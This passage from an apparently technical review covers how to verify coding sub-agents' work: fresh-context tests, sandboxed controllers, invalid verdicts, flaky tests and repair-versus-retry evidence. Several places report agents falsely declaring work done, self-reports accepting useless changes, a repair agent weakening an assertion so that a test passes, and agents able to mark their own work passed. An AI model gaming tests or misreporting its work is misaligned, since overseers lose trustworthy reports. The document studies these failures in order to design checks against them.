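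Reading the code too early also made the verifier miss questions that the specification left open. Sion and April deliberately left parts of one specification unclear, such as whether a rule to ignore capitalization applied to letters outside the basic English alphabet. The verifier that had only the specification raised this question in four of five runs. The one that saw the code from the start never did, probably because the code already implemented one answer, right or wrong.

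The evidence on triggered faults suggests dividing the work more strictly. One agent could read the code and propose inputs, and another could work out the expected results from the description alone. For the list of 1,001 intervals, the second agent could check general properties instead of calculating the whole output. None of these studies tested this arrangement.

### Three kinds of independence

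Tests can be independent of the code in three ways, which protect against different errors:

| Kind of independence | What it can remove | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | Results copied from the code, and cases its author overlooked | Misreadings that the same model repeats |
| Different model | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes that models share, and errors in the description |
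| Different source of truth | Misreadings of the description | Errors in the new source, and faults outside its scope |

**Fresh context.** In Sion and April's experiment, the builder followed several subtle rules correctly but never tested them. One rule was that the key preventing duplicate payments must be tied to the user rather than the login session. The builder's tests never detected the two planted faults of this type, while the verifier's two-phase tests detected them in 6 of 10 cases. Across all 46 faults, the verifier did better on 11, the builder did better on one, and they tied on 34. This fits AgentCoder's finding that tests were more accurate when separate agents wrote the code and the tests than when one agent wrote both.

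*VerifierBench* (2026) describes a similar blind spot in agents that write programs to check other agents' solutions. Sixteen of these checking programs contained a restriction that the task did not justify. For eight of them, the agent tested the program only on solutions that the restriction allowed, so more tests of that sort would not have exposed the mistake.

Using a different model as the verifier did not improve fault detection in Sion and April's experiment. The two-phase tests detected 85.1% of the planted faults with GPT-5.5 as the verifier, compared with 95.4% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The researchers compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may simply have been the weaker tester. It also used about half as many tokens. However, GPT-5.5 caused fewer false rejections. After the researchers corrected a defect in the program that ran the tests, its tests blocked none of 15 correct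 programs, while those from Claude Sonnet 5.5 blocked eight.

Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-launch program, but replaced the people with coding agents built on models from several companies. The researchers ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that passed an initial screening. On 429 of those inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

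Even with only partial independence, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs when groups of three programs decided each answer by majority vote. A second model may therefore be worth using for tests, but the case for a fresh context is stronger, because it requires few extra resources and is supported by direct evidence from test writing.

A fresh context or a different model does not correct a misleading task description. That requires a different source of truth. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang et al., 2026) added a false statement to programming tasks without changing what counted as correct. For the interval function, such a statement might be that no two input intervals share an endpoint. Models wrote 64 programs for each task, and a selector used generated tests to choose one. In all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, the false statement lowered the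 chosen program's chance of being correct by 4 to 14 points.

The tests reflected the same false statement. With three sizes of the Qwen2.5-Coder model, the share of tests that included an input contradicting the statement fell by 9.6 to 18.9 points, with the largest drop in the largest model. He et al. then removed the statement from the test writer's prompt while keeping the same programs. The selector passed over correct programs less often, although the programs still came from the misleading description.

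In practice, nobody knows which sentence to remove, so the gate needs evidence from elsewhere. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points to tools that do not depend on the model's expected outputs. A static analyser checks for known kinds of mistake without running the code, and a sanitiser checks for errors such as invalid memory access while it runs. A fuzzer tries many unusual inputs to find crashes. Like the implicit oracle, these tools would miss the interval fault. A proof checker could catch it, but only if someone had written a formal specification requiring touching intervals to be merged.

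When a coding sub-agent and a validation agent misread a task in the same way, the independent source needed to catch the fault usually has to be a person, an existing program or a document such as a standard. If the task description said only "merge overlapping intervals", both agents could decide that touching intervals do not overlap, even with different models and no shared context. An example from the user showing that [1,3] and [3,5] become [1,5] would expose the fault. Without one, the validation agent should ask how to treat shared endpoints before it writes the expected result.

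## Running the tests in a sandbox and reaching a verdict

Once the validation agent has written its tests, an ordinary program called a controller should set up the sandbox, run the tests, and read and record the results. Jarmak recommends that the agent have control over only the change it proposes, while one controller manages the sandbox and another decides whether the code may move on. This prevents an agent from passing its own work by writing "passed" in a status file or omitting failed checks.

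### One run, step by step

Suppose the sub-agent has changed `<` to `<=` in the interval function and submits it again. The controller works from a short contract like this one:

```text
code:     4f1c9e
tests:    8b20d7
image:    python-merge-12
command:  python -m pytest tests/test_merge.py --junitxml=report.xml
expect:   exit status 0, and 3 passing tests in report.xml
limits:   60 seconds, 1 GB memory, 200 MB disk, 64 processes
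network:  off
```

The system sets the command and the limits before the sub-agent starts work. A run then has six steps:

1. The controller copies the code and the tests into an empty workspace. It identifies each by a hash, a fingerprint that changes if any byte of the files changes.
2. It loads an image, which is a saved file system with Python and the required packages already installed. A lock file fixes the version of every package, so that rebuilding the image a month later gives the same result.
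3. It limits time, memory, disk space and the number of processes, and turns off the network unless the task needs a particular service.
4. It runs the command in the contract, which the sub-agent cannot change.
5. It saves the output, the test report, a note of any limit that stopped the run, and the exit status. This is the number a program returns when it ends, with zero meaning success.
6. It stops every process that the run started and discards the workspace.

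Turning off the network makes the verdict more repeatable. If the network is on, code that relies on an undeclared package might download it and pass, then fail on another machine.

Reusing a workspace is faster, but files from one attempt can then affect the next. A common compromise is to keep the container running and replace only the files. *SkillSpec* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does this when checking for defects in skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for agents. It gives each suspected defect a fresh workspace, up to three attempts and 600 seconds per run. A clean sandbox makes a run repeatable, but it cannot correct a test that checks the wrong thing. Human reviewers confirmed only 67.1% of the 621 code defects that this process had validated, and judged the rest to be false alarms or unclear.

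### Containers, filters and small virtual machines

The main ways to isolate a test run differ in how much they share with the host machine, especially whether they share its kernel, the core of the operating system that manages memory, files and devices.

| Method | What separates the code from the host | Usual start-up cost |
|---|---|---|
| System-call filter | A list of the requests that the program may make to the kernel | Almost none |
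| Container | Its own view of files, processes and network, on the host's kernel | Under a second, once the image is on the machine |
| Small virtual machine | Its own kernel, on simulated hardware | From about a tenth of a second to a few seconds |

A filter alone doesn't provide a clean copy of the files or limit memory, so most systems use it together with a container. It can also cause false failures, because a program that makes a blocked request gets an error that looks like a fault in the code. A virtual machine gives the most repeatable environment because it keeps the kernel version the same, as well as the packages.

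Start-up time is rarely a good reason to choose one form of isolation over another. Amazon's Firecracker can start a small virtual machine in about 125 milliseconds, while installing a large project's packages can take minutes. Building an image with the packages already installed therefore saves far more time than choosing a lighter form of isolation. For functions like `merge`, a container with a standard filter is enough.

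### How much time and memory to allow

Resource limits that are too tight can make correct code fail. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, with six different resource settings. When the system killed any container that exceeded the task's stated needs, the infrastructure error rate was 5.8%. It fell to 2.1% when containers could use three times the stated amount, and to 0.5% with no cap.

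Most of the runs that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway, and tripling the limit did not measurably change the success rate. Removing it raised the success rate by 6 percentage points over the strict setting, partly because agents could then install large packages and use memory-intensive methods. A gate that runs three unit tests needs far less memory than an agent doing a whole task, so I don't expect the same error rates. But the crashes had a cause that applies to any sandbox: when the guaranteed memory and the kill limit are the same, a brief spike in memory use ends the run. Anthropic recommends setting the two separately.

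For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers first ran the tasks with generous resource limits, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. A gate that checks sub-agents' code can set its limits in a similar way, by measuring the resources that correct code from the same project uses and allowing several times as much.

### How a run can give a false verdict

An exit status of zero shows only that the last process ended normally. A test runner that finds no tests may still return zero, as Python's built-in `unittest` did before version 3.12. The widely used runner `pytest` returns 5 instead. A shell can also lose a failure:

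```bash
python -m pytest tests/test_merge.py | tee log.txt
```

Here `tee` saves a copy of the output. By default, the shell returns the exit status of the last command in the pipeline, `tee`, so it is zero even if all three tests fail. In Bash, `set -o pipefail` prevents this. Checking that the report lists three passing tests protects against both problems.

A missing package can look like a bug in the sub-agent's code. If the image lacks a package that the tests import, `pytest` cannot load the test file and exits with status 2. It exits with the same status if a syntax error in the sub-agent's function stops the file from loading. To tell the two apart, the controller can, for example, run the last accepted version of the project with its existing tests in the same image. If that run fails too, the environment is broken.

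Faults in the test environment can look like a lack of ability in the agent for a long time. A May update to Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks, and agents then solved several that no agent had solved before. The largest gains came on tasks whose failures were due to drift, mismatched resources or misspecification.

Time-outs are harder to interpret. The code may contain an endless loop, the machine may be busy, or the time limit may be stricter than the task description requires, as with AgentCoder's test on a list of 100,000 numbers.

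A process left running from an earlier test can lead to a verdict on the wrong code. Suppose a sub-agent writes a web service, and the first run leaves its server listening on port 8000. In the second run, the new version's server cannot open that port and exits, so the tests send their requests to the old server. The controller then records the old code's result for the new code.

Poor record-keeping can do the same. Suppose the interval function passes, and the sub-agent then rewrites it to save memory and brings back the `<`. If the record shows only that the branch called "merge" passed, the faulty version will appear to have passed too. Jarmak therefore ties each verdict to the exact version of the code, the verifier and the environment, and any edit to the code voids the verdict.

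### Flaky tests

A flaky test can pass and fail on the same code, for example because it depends on timing, a network service or which test ran before it. In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, Ge and Zhang (2026) examined 4.9 million builds from 1,960 open-source Java projects. A build here is one run of a project's automated steps, which often include its tests. Not counting builds that had only been waiting for approval, 52,610 were rerun without any change to the code, and 67.7% of those changed outcome.

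Developers mostly rerun builds they already suspect, so this does not mean that two thirds of all failures are false. The flaky builds found this way made up about 0.7% of all builds, but the true share is probably higher because most builds ran only once. A single rerun is also weak evidence, since 29% of the flaky builds needed more than one rerun before the outcome changed, and some needed as many as 20.

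The most common causes of failure were flaky tests, network problems and trouble obtaining packages. A sandbox with no network and with its packages already installed should avoid most failures of the last two kinds, but not those caused by flaky tests.

Small rates of random failure add up when code must pass every test. If each of 20 tests fails at random 1% of the time, the gate rejects correct code in 18% of runs.

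Rerunning a test until it passes is a bad remedy for inconsistent results. Suppose a function has a timing fault that makes its test fail 70% of the time. A single run accepts the function 30% of the time, but a gate that allows four runs and accepts any pass does so 76% of the time. Requiring three passes in a row would reduce this to 2.7%, but it would also reject more correct code and take more computing time. Jarmak wants every rerun recorded, so that a pass on the fourth try does not look like a pass on the first.

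Tests with random inputs need different treatment. If the faulty interval function passes a property-based test on one run and fails it on the next, the most likely reason is that only the second run drew two touching intervals. The controller should save the failing input and rerun the test with it. If the test fails every time, the fault is real.

### Pass, fail or invalid

These problems call for a third verdict besides pass and fail. An invalid run is one that provides no sound evidence about the code. The controller can decide in this order:

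1. If the code, tests or image differ from the versions in the contract, the run is invalid.
2. If the sandbox does not start, or the control fails in it, the run is invalid.
3. If a time or memory limit stopped the run, repeat it in a new sandbox with more headroom. If the same limit stops it again while the control finishes normally, the code fails.
4. If the code does not compile or load, it fails.
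5. If the report is missing or lists fewer tests than expected, the run is invalid.
6. If a test fails, repeat it several times on the same code with the same input. If it always fails, the code fails. If the results differ, the run is invalid until someone finds the cause.
7. If every expected test passed and the exit status is zero, the code passes. Anything else is invalid.

A failure goes back to the sub-agent with the evidence. An invalid run also blocks the code, but it should not count against the sub-agent's retry limit, because the fix is to repair the environment or the test and then rerun the test. Counting invalid runs as passes would raise α, and counting them as failures would lower β.

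Leaving invalid runs out of the statistics can also mislead, because the remaining runs may not be typical. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Infrastructure trouble ruled out the other 23. If those 23 were unusually hard, the scores were slightly too high. A gate should therefore report how many runs were invalid.

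### Why an agent's report is not enough

Running tests takes more effort than asking the sub-agent whether its code works, but the sub-agent's answer depends on its context, which may not match the files. Jarmak relays one developer's account of an agent that resumed an earlier attempt. It found a clean workspace and a nearly finished task list, ticked off the remaining steps and declared the job done, although neither attempt had changed any code.

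The 54 claimed improvements, 56% of them false, come from an experiment in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026). An agent edited a sign-up page to increase sign-ups. A program calculated how many simulated users would sign up, based on features such as the number of steps and the length of the text, but the agent could not see how the program worked.

A gate decided after each round whether to keep the change. Park and Choi compared three gates, with 18 rounds for each:

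| Basis of the gate's verdict | Changes that did not help: accepted | Changes that helped: rejected | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files | 4 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 86.7 |
| The measured sign-ups | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 |

The gate that relied on the agent was used in only 18 of the 54 rounds, and it accepted every change. Sign-ups on its pages peaked at an average of 95, and later changes then reduced them by 19%. The last gate has a perfect record by definition, because it used the same measurements that determined which changes had helped.

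The experiment was a pilot with one agent model and three runs per gate, so the exact rates mean little. Jarmak calls the testbed preregistered, but Park and Choi say they had not completed the step that would have frozen their plan.

The task was also unusually hard to judge by reading, since nothing in the files showed how the simulated users would react. A second task had requirements that were visible in the files, such as exactly three sign-up steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The stronger model made no mistakes on that task, while the agent's own claims were still wrong half the time. Most unit-tested code falls between these two tasks in how hard it is to judge by reading. A strong model can often spot a `<` that should be `<=`, but it has to work out what the code will do, while a test run shows it directly.

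Measurements can miss faults too. When the agent removed the step that verified email addresses, sign-ups rose, although some of the extra ones might have been worthless. The gate based on sign-ups would accept that change, just as a test suite accepts any fault it doesn't check for.

A coding agent can avoid some false claims by running its own program, but not every agent does. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, had six models build the same task-management service from specifications in five formats, with 15 trials per model. The agents had a tool for running commands. The table shows how often they ran the program's demo from end to end at least once:

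| Model | Trials with an end-to-end run |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% |

All six models did run the compiler, which checks types but not behaviour. Newer models probably test their work more often, and results from one small TypeScript system cannot show how these models behave elsewhere. The rates also don't account for when the run took place, so an agent that ran the demo once and then edited the code still counts as having run it, even if the version it submitted was never run.

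## What happens after a failed test: diagnosis, repair and retry

When a test fails, the system should find the cause before it changes anything, because repairing the wrong part can break something that worked. The fault may be in the sub-agent's code, in code it received from another sub-agent, in the test, in the sandbox or in the task description.

### The retry loop

The procedure fits in a short loop:

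```text
best = code
repeat:
    run every test on the code
    if all tests pass: accept the code and stop

    find the cause of the failure
        environment:   repair the sandbox and run again
        test:          correct the test from the task description and run again
        unclear task:  ask the coordinating agent, update the tests and run again
        code:          go on

    if the code passes more tests than best: best = code
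    if no retries remain, or the last two retries brought no progress:
        return best, marked as failing, and stop

    use up one retry
    if the last retry brought no progress: write new code from the description
    otherwise: choose the feedback and repair best
```

A retry makes no progress if the new code passes no more tests than the best earlier version. Only failures caused by faults in the code count toward the retry limit. Failures with other causes need a separate limit, because a system that keeps correcting its tests could otherwise run forever. When a test changes, the system has to rerun the best earlier version, since its old score is no longer valid.

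The loop runs every test after each repair because a repair can break other behaviour. Suppose the sub-agent deletes the comparison from the interval function, so that it merges all intervals into one. The test for touching intervals now passes, but the test for separate intervals fails.

The loop keeps the best version because later attempts may be worse. *Detect–Repair–Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined repeated attempts to remove security flaws without changing what the program does. When the model could change a whole project, some repairs caused lasting regressions, and further attempts did not restore both security and function. Repairs were more stable when limited to one requirement, and most stable when limited to one file. A sub-agent should therefore get the smallest piece of code that contains the fault.

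The best version has still failed, so the coordinating agent must not treat it as finished work, as can happen under AgentForge's printed algorithm.

### Finding the cause

Running the last accepted version can rule out a broken sandbox, but telling a bad test from bad code is harder. Suppose the task is to merge intervals that overlap or share an endpoint. One test fails with "expected [(1, 5)], got [(1, 3), (3, 5)]" and another with "expected [(1, 4)], got [(1, 2), (3, 4)]". The messages look alike, and only by checking them against the task description can we tell that the code is wrong in the first case and the test is wrong in the second.

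*InterWebCoder* (2026) describes a system that generates web pages and scripts to test them. Fixed rules handle failures whose cause is clear. A time-out while waiting for an expected change is ambiguous, because the page may have done the wrong thing or the test may be too strict. In such cases, a language model reads the specification, the page, the script and the record of the run, including screenshots, and decides which part to repair.

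Rerunning a failing test on the program as it was before the change can also help show whether the test or the new code is at fault. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, the researchers did this for each failing test and blamed the test if it failed on the old version as well. A validation agent can use this method when the behaviour under test should have stayed the same. It doesn't work for a new function, which has no older version, or for a bug fix, where a good test should fail on the old code.

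Some tools treat every failure as a fault in the test. *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (2026) describes one that sends every failing test back to a model for correction. This suits regression testing, but it would stop a gate from rejecting faulty code, as would keeping only the passing tests.

Even a justified correction can leave a test useless. *SPARC* (2026), which covers test generation for C programs, reports a case in which the repair agent changed an assertion to match trivial output, so the test passed without running the algorithm it was supposed to check. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026) guards against weakened tests by having GPT-5.4 compare each repaired test with the version the project's developers wrote. A researcher also inspects a sample without seeing the model's verdict. A validation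 agent has no developers' version to compare with, so it should have to justify each change with a sentence from the task description. The coding sub-agent should not be able to make the change itself.

A correct test can still lead to a wrong diagnosis. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) classified models' failed repairs of regression errors, which are bugs introduced by a change to working code. In 44% of these failures, the model had misidentified the cause. In one case, the test name `leftInputUnclosed` led the model to a line that closed an input. The model deleted the line or put a condition around it, but the real cause was elsewhere. Another 24% of the failures were patches that passed all the available tests but were wrong.

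### When a repair round raises accuracy

Suppose the system misses the difference between bad tests and bad code, and sends every rejected program back for repair. Whether this helps depends on how many of those programs were already correct. Let p be the share of programs that are correct before the repair. With the gate's rates α and β, there are four groups:

| Program | Share of all programs | Effect of the repair round |
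|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | pβ | None |
| Correct, rejected | p(1 − β) | A share d breaks |
| Wrong, accepted | (1 − p)α | None |
| Wrong, rejected | (1 − p)(1 − α) | A share f becomes correct |

Subtracting the broken programs and adding the fixed ones gives the accuracy after one round:

**p′ = p − p(1 − β)d + (1 − p)(1 − α)f**

As an illustration, take β = 0.6, α = 0.3, f = 0.4 and d = 0.2. These rates are invented, but they show how the same tests and the same repair skill can have opposite effects:

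| Accuracy before | Correct programs broken | Wrong programs fixed | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.072 | 0.10 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.028 | 0.856 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.032 | 0.60 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.168 | 0.536 |

When 90% of the programs are correct to begin with, 84% of the rejected ones are correct, so most repairs start from working code. When only 40% are correct to begin with, that share falls to 28%. If p is the initial fraction of correct programs, repair breaks as many programs as it fixes when p = (1 − α)f / [(1 − α)f + (1 − β)d], which is about 0.78 with these rates. A repair round lowers accuracy when p is above that value and raises it when p is below.

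Better tests raise the break-even point. If β is 1, the gate rejects no correct code, so repair can't do any harm. A sub-agent that recognises bad tests and leaves its code alone also helps. Lowering d from 0.2 to 0.05 produces a rise from 0.90 to 0.91 instead of the fall to 0.856.

The formula covers only one round. The same rates would be wrong for the next round, because accepted programs have left the loop and the remaining ones are not typical. They include programs for the hardest tasks, as well as correct programs that will fail every time because their test is bad.

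### What generated tests did in practice

Chen, Tao and colleagues tested this kind of loop with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Each model wrote a program and ten tests for every task, ran the tests and had up to two rounds of repair. The tasks were the short exercises in HumanEval and MBPP, plus 450 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The researchers scored the programs with reference tests.

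The researchers compared three kinds of feedback. With a label, the model learned only that its program had failed. With detail, it also saw the failing input, the expected output and the actual output or error message. With an execution trace, it saw the values of variables before and after each block of code, but neither the expected output nor the verdict, and it had to judge for itself whether the program was right. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved after one round:

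| Benchmark and model | First attempt | Label | Detail | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HumanEval** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 92.1 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 93.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5 | 93.9 | 87.2 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 86.0 | 82.9 | 84.1 | 86.6 |
| **LiveCodeBench** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 49.3 | 46.4 | 47.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.8 | 55.3 | 54.4 | 57.1 |
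| Llama 3 70B | 30.2 | 27.8 | 25.3 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 35.8 | 34.2 | 32.4 | 36.2 |

On HumanEval, labels and details from the generated tests lowered every model's score because many test suites contained wrong expected outputs. A correct program fails any such suite. Only 59.2% of GPT-4o's suites had no wrong outputs, so β, the chance that a correct program passes, was probably about 0.6.

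The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of d. Only 56.7% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's test suites were entirely correct, so the tests must have rejected correct programs on about 41% of the tasks. One round with detailed feedback lowered the model's score by 7.3 points, so it must have broken at least about 18% of those correct programs.

A wrong generated test can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. In one example, GPT-4o was asked to find the last position where the values in a list decrease, and the first program was correct. A generated test expected 1, but the right answer was 4. After seeing the failure, GPT-4o changed its correct reading of the task to match the test. When it was given the execution trace instead, it left the program unchanged.

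LiveCodeBench is harder than HumanEval and MBPP, so more of the rejected programs are really wrong. GPT-4o gained 3.3 points on LiveCodeBench with labels, nearly all from medium problems, where its score rose from 33.1% to 41.1%. On HumanEval and MBPP, false rejections outnumbered true ones. The paper's explanation of the LiveCodeBench gain only works if true rejections outnumbered false ones on that benchmark, although one sentence in the paper reverses the two.

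A low starting score did not guarantee a gain, however. Llama 3 70B started at 30.2% on LiveCodeBench, and its score still fell with labels and details, mainly on easy problems. After two rounds with details, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on hard problems fell from 16.4% to 8.6%. The rates in the formula change with the task, and a model that can't solve a problem is also likely to write wrong tests for it.

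With detailed feedback and two rounds of repair on the extended version of MBPP, reference tests raised Llama 3 70B's score from 71.2% to 78.6%, while generated tests lowered it to 63.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 77.0% to 86.0% with reference tests and fell to 75.4% with generated ones. Some of the gain may have come because the models saw answers that also counted towards the score, but the losses show that the models could repair code and that the tests they generated were the problem.

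When GPT-4o wrote 20 tests per HumanEval task instead of 10, the share of fully correct test suites fell from 59.2% to 48.2%, and its score after one round of repair with detailed feedback fell slightly, from 89.0% to 87.8%.

Execution traces usually gave small gains. They use the test's input but not its expected output, which is less reliable. The model then has to judge from the description whether each step makes sense, and it sometimes gets this wrong. On the extended MBPP, traces lowered Llama 3 70B's score by 1.6 points. Stronger models should write better tests, but they also get more first attempts right, so a given rate of false rejection can still do harm.

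When generated tests are used to accept or reject a sub-agent's code, it is safest to present a failure to the sub-agent as a question. The feedback should include the input, the actual output and the sentence in the description that the expected output is based on, and the sub-agent should be free to answer that the test is wrong.

### Which errors feedback removes

An error message can be accurate and still not lead to a correct program. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed. Seven models had written them in C, C++, Java and Rust for 1,651 contest problems. In the part of the study that tested feedback, a model had up to two further attempts after a failure. These were the results for some common errors:

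| Original error | Not fixed | Partly fixed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 19.6% | 68.0% | 12.4% |
| Undeclared variable | 23.6% | 71.0% | 5.3% |
| Incompatible types | 33.7% | 58.5% | 7.8% |
| Access outside an array's bounds | 67.5% | 28.1% | 4.5% |

"Fixed" means the program passed every test. For the first three errors, which stop a program from compiling, "partly fixed" means the error disappeared but some tests still failed. For the last error, which occurs while a program runs, "partly fixed" means the new program ran to the end but gave wrong output. Any new crash or compilation error counted as "not fixed", so the standard was stricter for the runtime error.

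Nogueira and colleagues conclude that feedback reliably resolves missing-import errors, which disappeared in 80% of cases. Only one program in eight then passed all the tests, because the compiler had stopped at the import and the rest of the program was usually wrong too. A retry loop should therefore count a new, later failure as possible progress, even if the program still passes no tests.

Most of the models in this study were small, and the strongest were GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-oss 120B. The error classification also left out programs that ran normally but gave wrong answers, which are the failures unit tests are mainly meant to catch.

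*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) included wrong answers and found much higher repair rates on easier Python exercises. Seven models had up to four rounds to repair their HumanEval programs, using error messages from the benchmark's own tests. They repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name, 66% of those with invalid syntax and 45% of those that gave a wrong answer. The error message for an undefined name points to the fault, while a wrong answer shows only that something went wrong earlier.

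Faults that depend on something outside the code are also hard to repair. In *PhantomRun* (2026), models had up to five tries at fixing compilation errors in software for embedded devices. On average, they fixed 65% of syntax errors but only 31% of errors involving hardware dependencies.

Asking the model for a diagnosis can help. When Arimbur had Llama 3.3 70B explain the error and its root cause before changing the code, two repair rounds raised its HumanEval score by 12.2 points, compared with 6.7 for a plain request to fix the code. Llama 3.1 8B gained 11.6 points with the diagnosis and 9.8 without it. The first-attempt scores varied between runs, by up to three points for the larger model, so the exact differences are uncertain.

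Some successful repairs correct how a program handles input and output rather than how it solves the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none of 50 LiveCodeBench problems at first and eight after repair, partly because the contest format requires programs to read and write data in a particular way. Specifying the interface clearly could have avoided some of those retries.

### Repair or a new attempt

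Every repair uses computing time that could have been used to write a new program. Comparing one attempt with five rounds of repair therefore exaggerates the value of the feedback, because some tasks would have succeeded on a second attempt without it. This applies to AgentCoder, whose gains came mostly in the first round, and to many other retry systems.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repair with fresh sampling more fairly, by giving both the same number of programs and using the full reference tests for both. On the APPS programming problems, GPT-4 did best when it wrote several different programs before repairing any. Ten programs with one repair each succeeded 1.05 times as often as 20 fresh programs, while two programs with ten repairs each succeeded 0.97 times as often as 22 fresh ones. More starting points make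 it more likely that one is close to a correct solution.

Poor explanations of the failures made repair less successful. When GPT-4 explained what was wrong with its programs, 33.3% of the repairs succeeded, versus 52.6% when human programmers did. On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 from people.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the effect of feedback from the effect of another attempt. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder had up to eight retries on 378 MBPP tasks. Each retry used one of four prompts, and the reference tests decided when to stop:

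| What the model saw on each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Only the original task | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a request to diagnose first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, starting again gained 18.3 points over a single attempt, while repair with test output gained 12.2. Showing a model the test output had no measurable advantage over telling it only that its code had failed, for any of the three models. Starting again also used the fewest tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

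Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to stay close to it. Models that saw the program returned a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started again. Anchoring was about equally strong at every model size, but it harmed the better models less because their first attempts were closer to correct. The same pattern appeared in two DeepSeek-Coder models.

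Arimbur's larger models benefited more from repair. The table compares up to five attempts with repair to five independent programs, again on HumanEval:

| Model | Solved with repair | Solved with fresh programs | Tokens, repair | Tokens, fresh programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |
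| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |

Arimbur concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens, but the comparison favours repair because it stopped at the first success, while the fresh-program condition generated five programs for every problem. A gate can stop fresh attempts at the first success too. For Qwen3 32B, generating one program for every problem used about 45,000 tokens and solved 88% of the problems. Four more attempts at the remaining 12% would bring the total to at most about 66,000, if those problems used no more tokens than average. Repair used 102,000. The conditions also differed in randomness, since repair always took the model's most likely output and fresh sampling did not.

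The evidence that repair beats fresh attempts for the same amount of compute is weak, even for the larger of these models. Models trained to reason at length show a similar pattern. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that independent attempts did better than a chain in which the model reviews or redoes its last answer. With Qwen3 models, accuracy sometimes fell as the chain got longer.

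All of these comparisons of code repair used reliable tests, which a validation agent doesn't have. If a test expects the wrong output, a fresh attempt that never sees the test cannot copy that output. But correct programs will keep failing the test, and the first program to pass may share its mistake. Each fresh attempt also gives wrong code another chance to pass, which limits what repeated sampling can achieve.

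A few retries are enough in most cases. In Arimbur's experiments, the first two repair rounds produced 76% to 95% of the total gain. In Verma's, the first two retries produced about half the gain from eight retries. A reasonable policy is to repair once when the error message points to a specific fault, such as a missing import, and to start again if that fails. The error message can change without the code getting closer to correct. On one problem, Llama 4 Maverick's successive attempts produced a wrong answer, an undefined name, two more wrong answers and a time-out.

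### Starting again on long jobs

Retrying a short function takes little compute, but an agent working in a large repository may use most of its token budget finding the relevant code. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 147,002 recorded attempts at repository tasks, by four combinations of model and agent software, to examine whether a monitor could identify failing attempts after 20,000 tokens and restart them. The original attempt and the restart were limited to 75,000 tokens in total.

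The monitor's scores separated hard tasks from easy ones to some extent, but when given a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, it ranked them correctly only about half the time, no better than chance. Restarting the lowest-scoring half of the attempts solved 5 to 8 percentage points fewer tasks than letting every attempt continue. Each replacement attempt had only 55,000 tokens left and had to explore the repository again.

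These restarts came before the agent had finished, so they provide little evidence about attempts that have already failed good tests. They do give a reason not to abandon a long attempt because its first steps look unpromising. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate a failure monitor together with the action that follows its alarm and the chance of success with the remaining budget. Restarting after an accurate alarm does not help if the new attempt is just as likely to fail.

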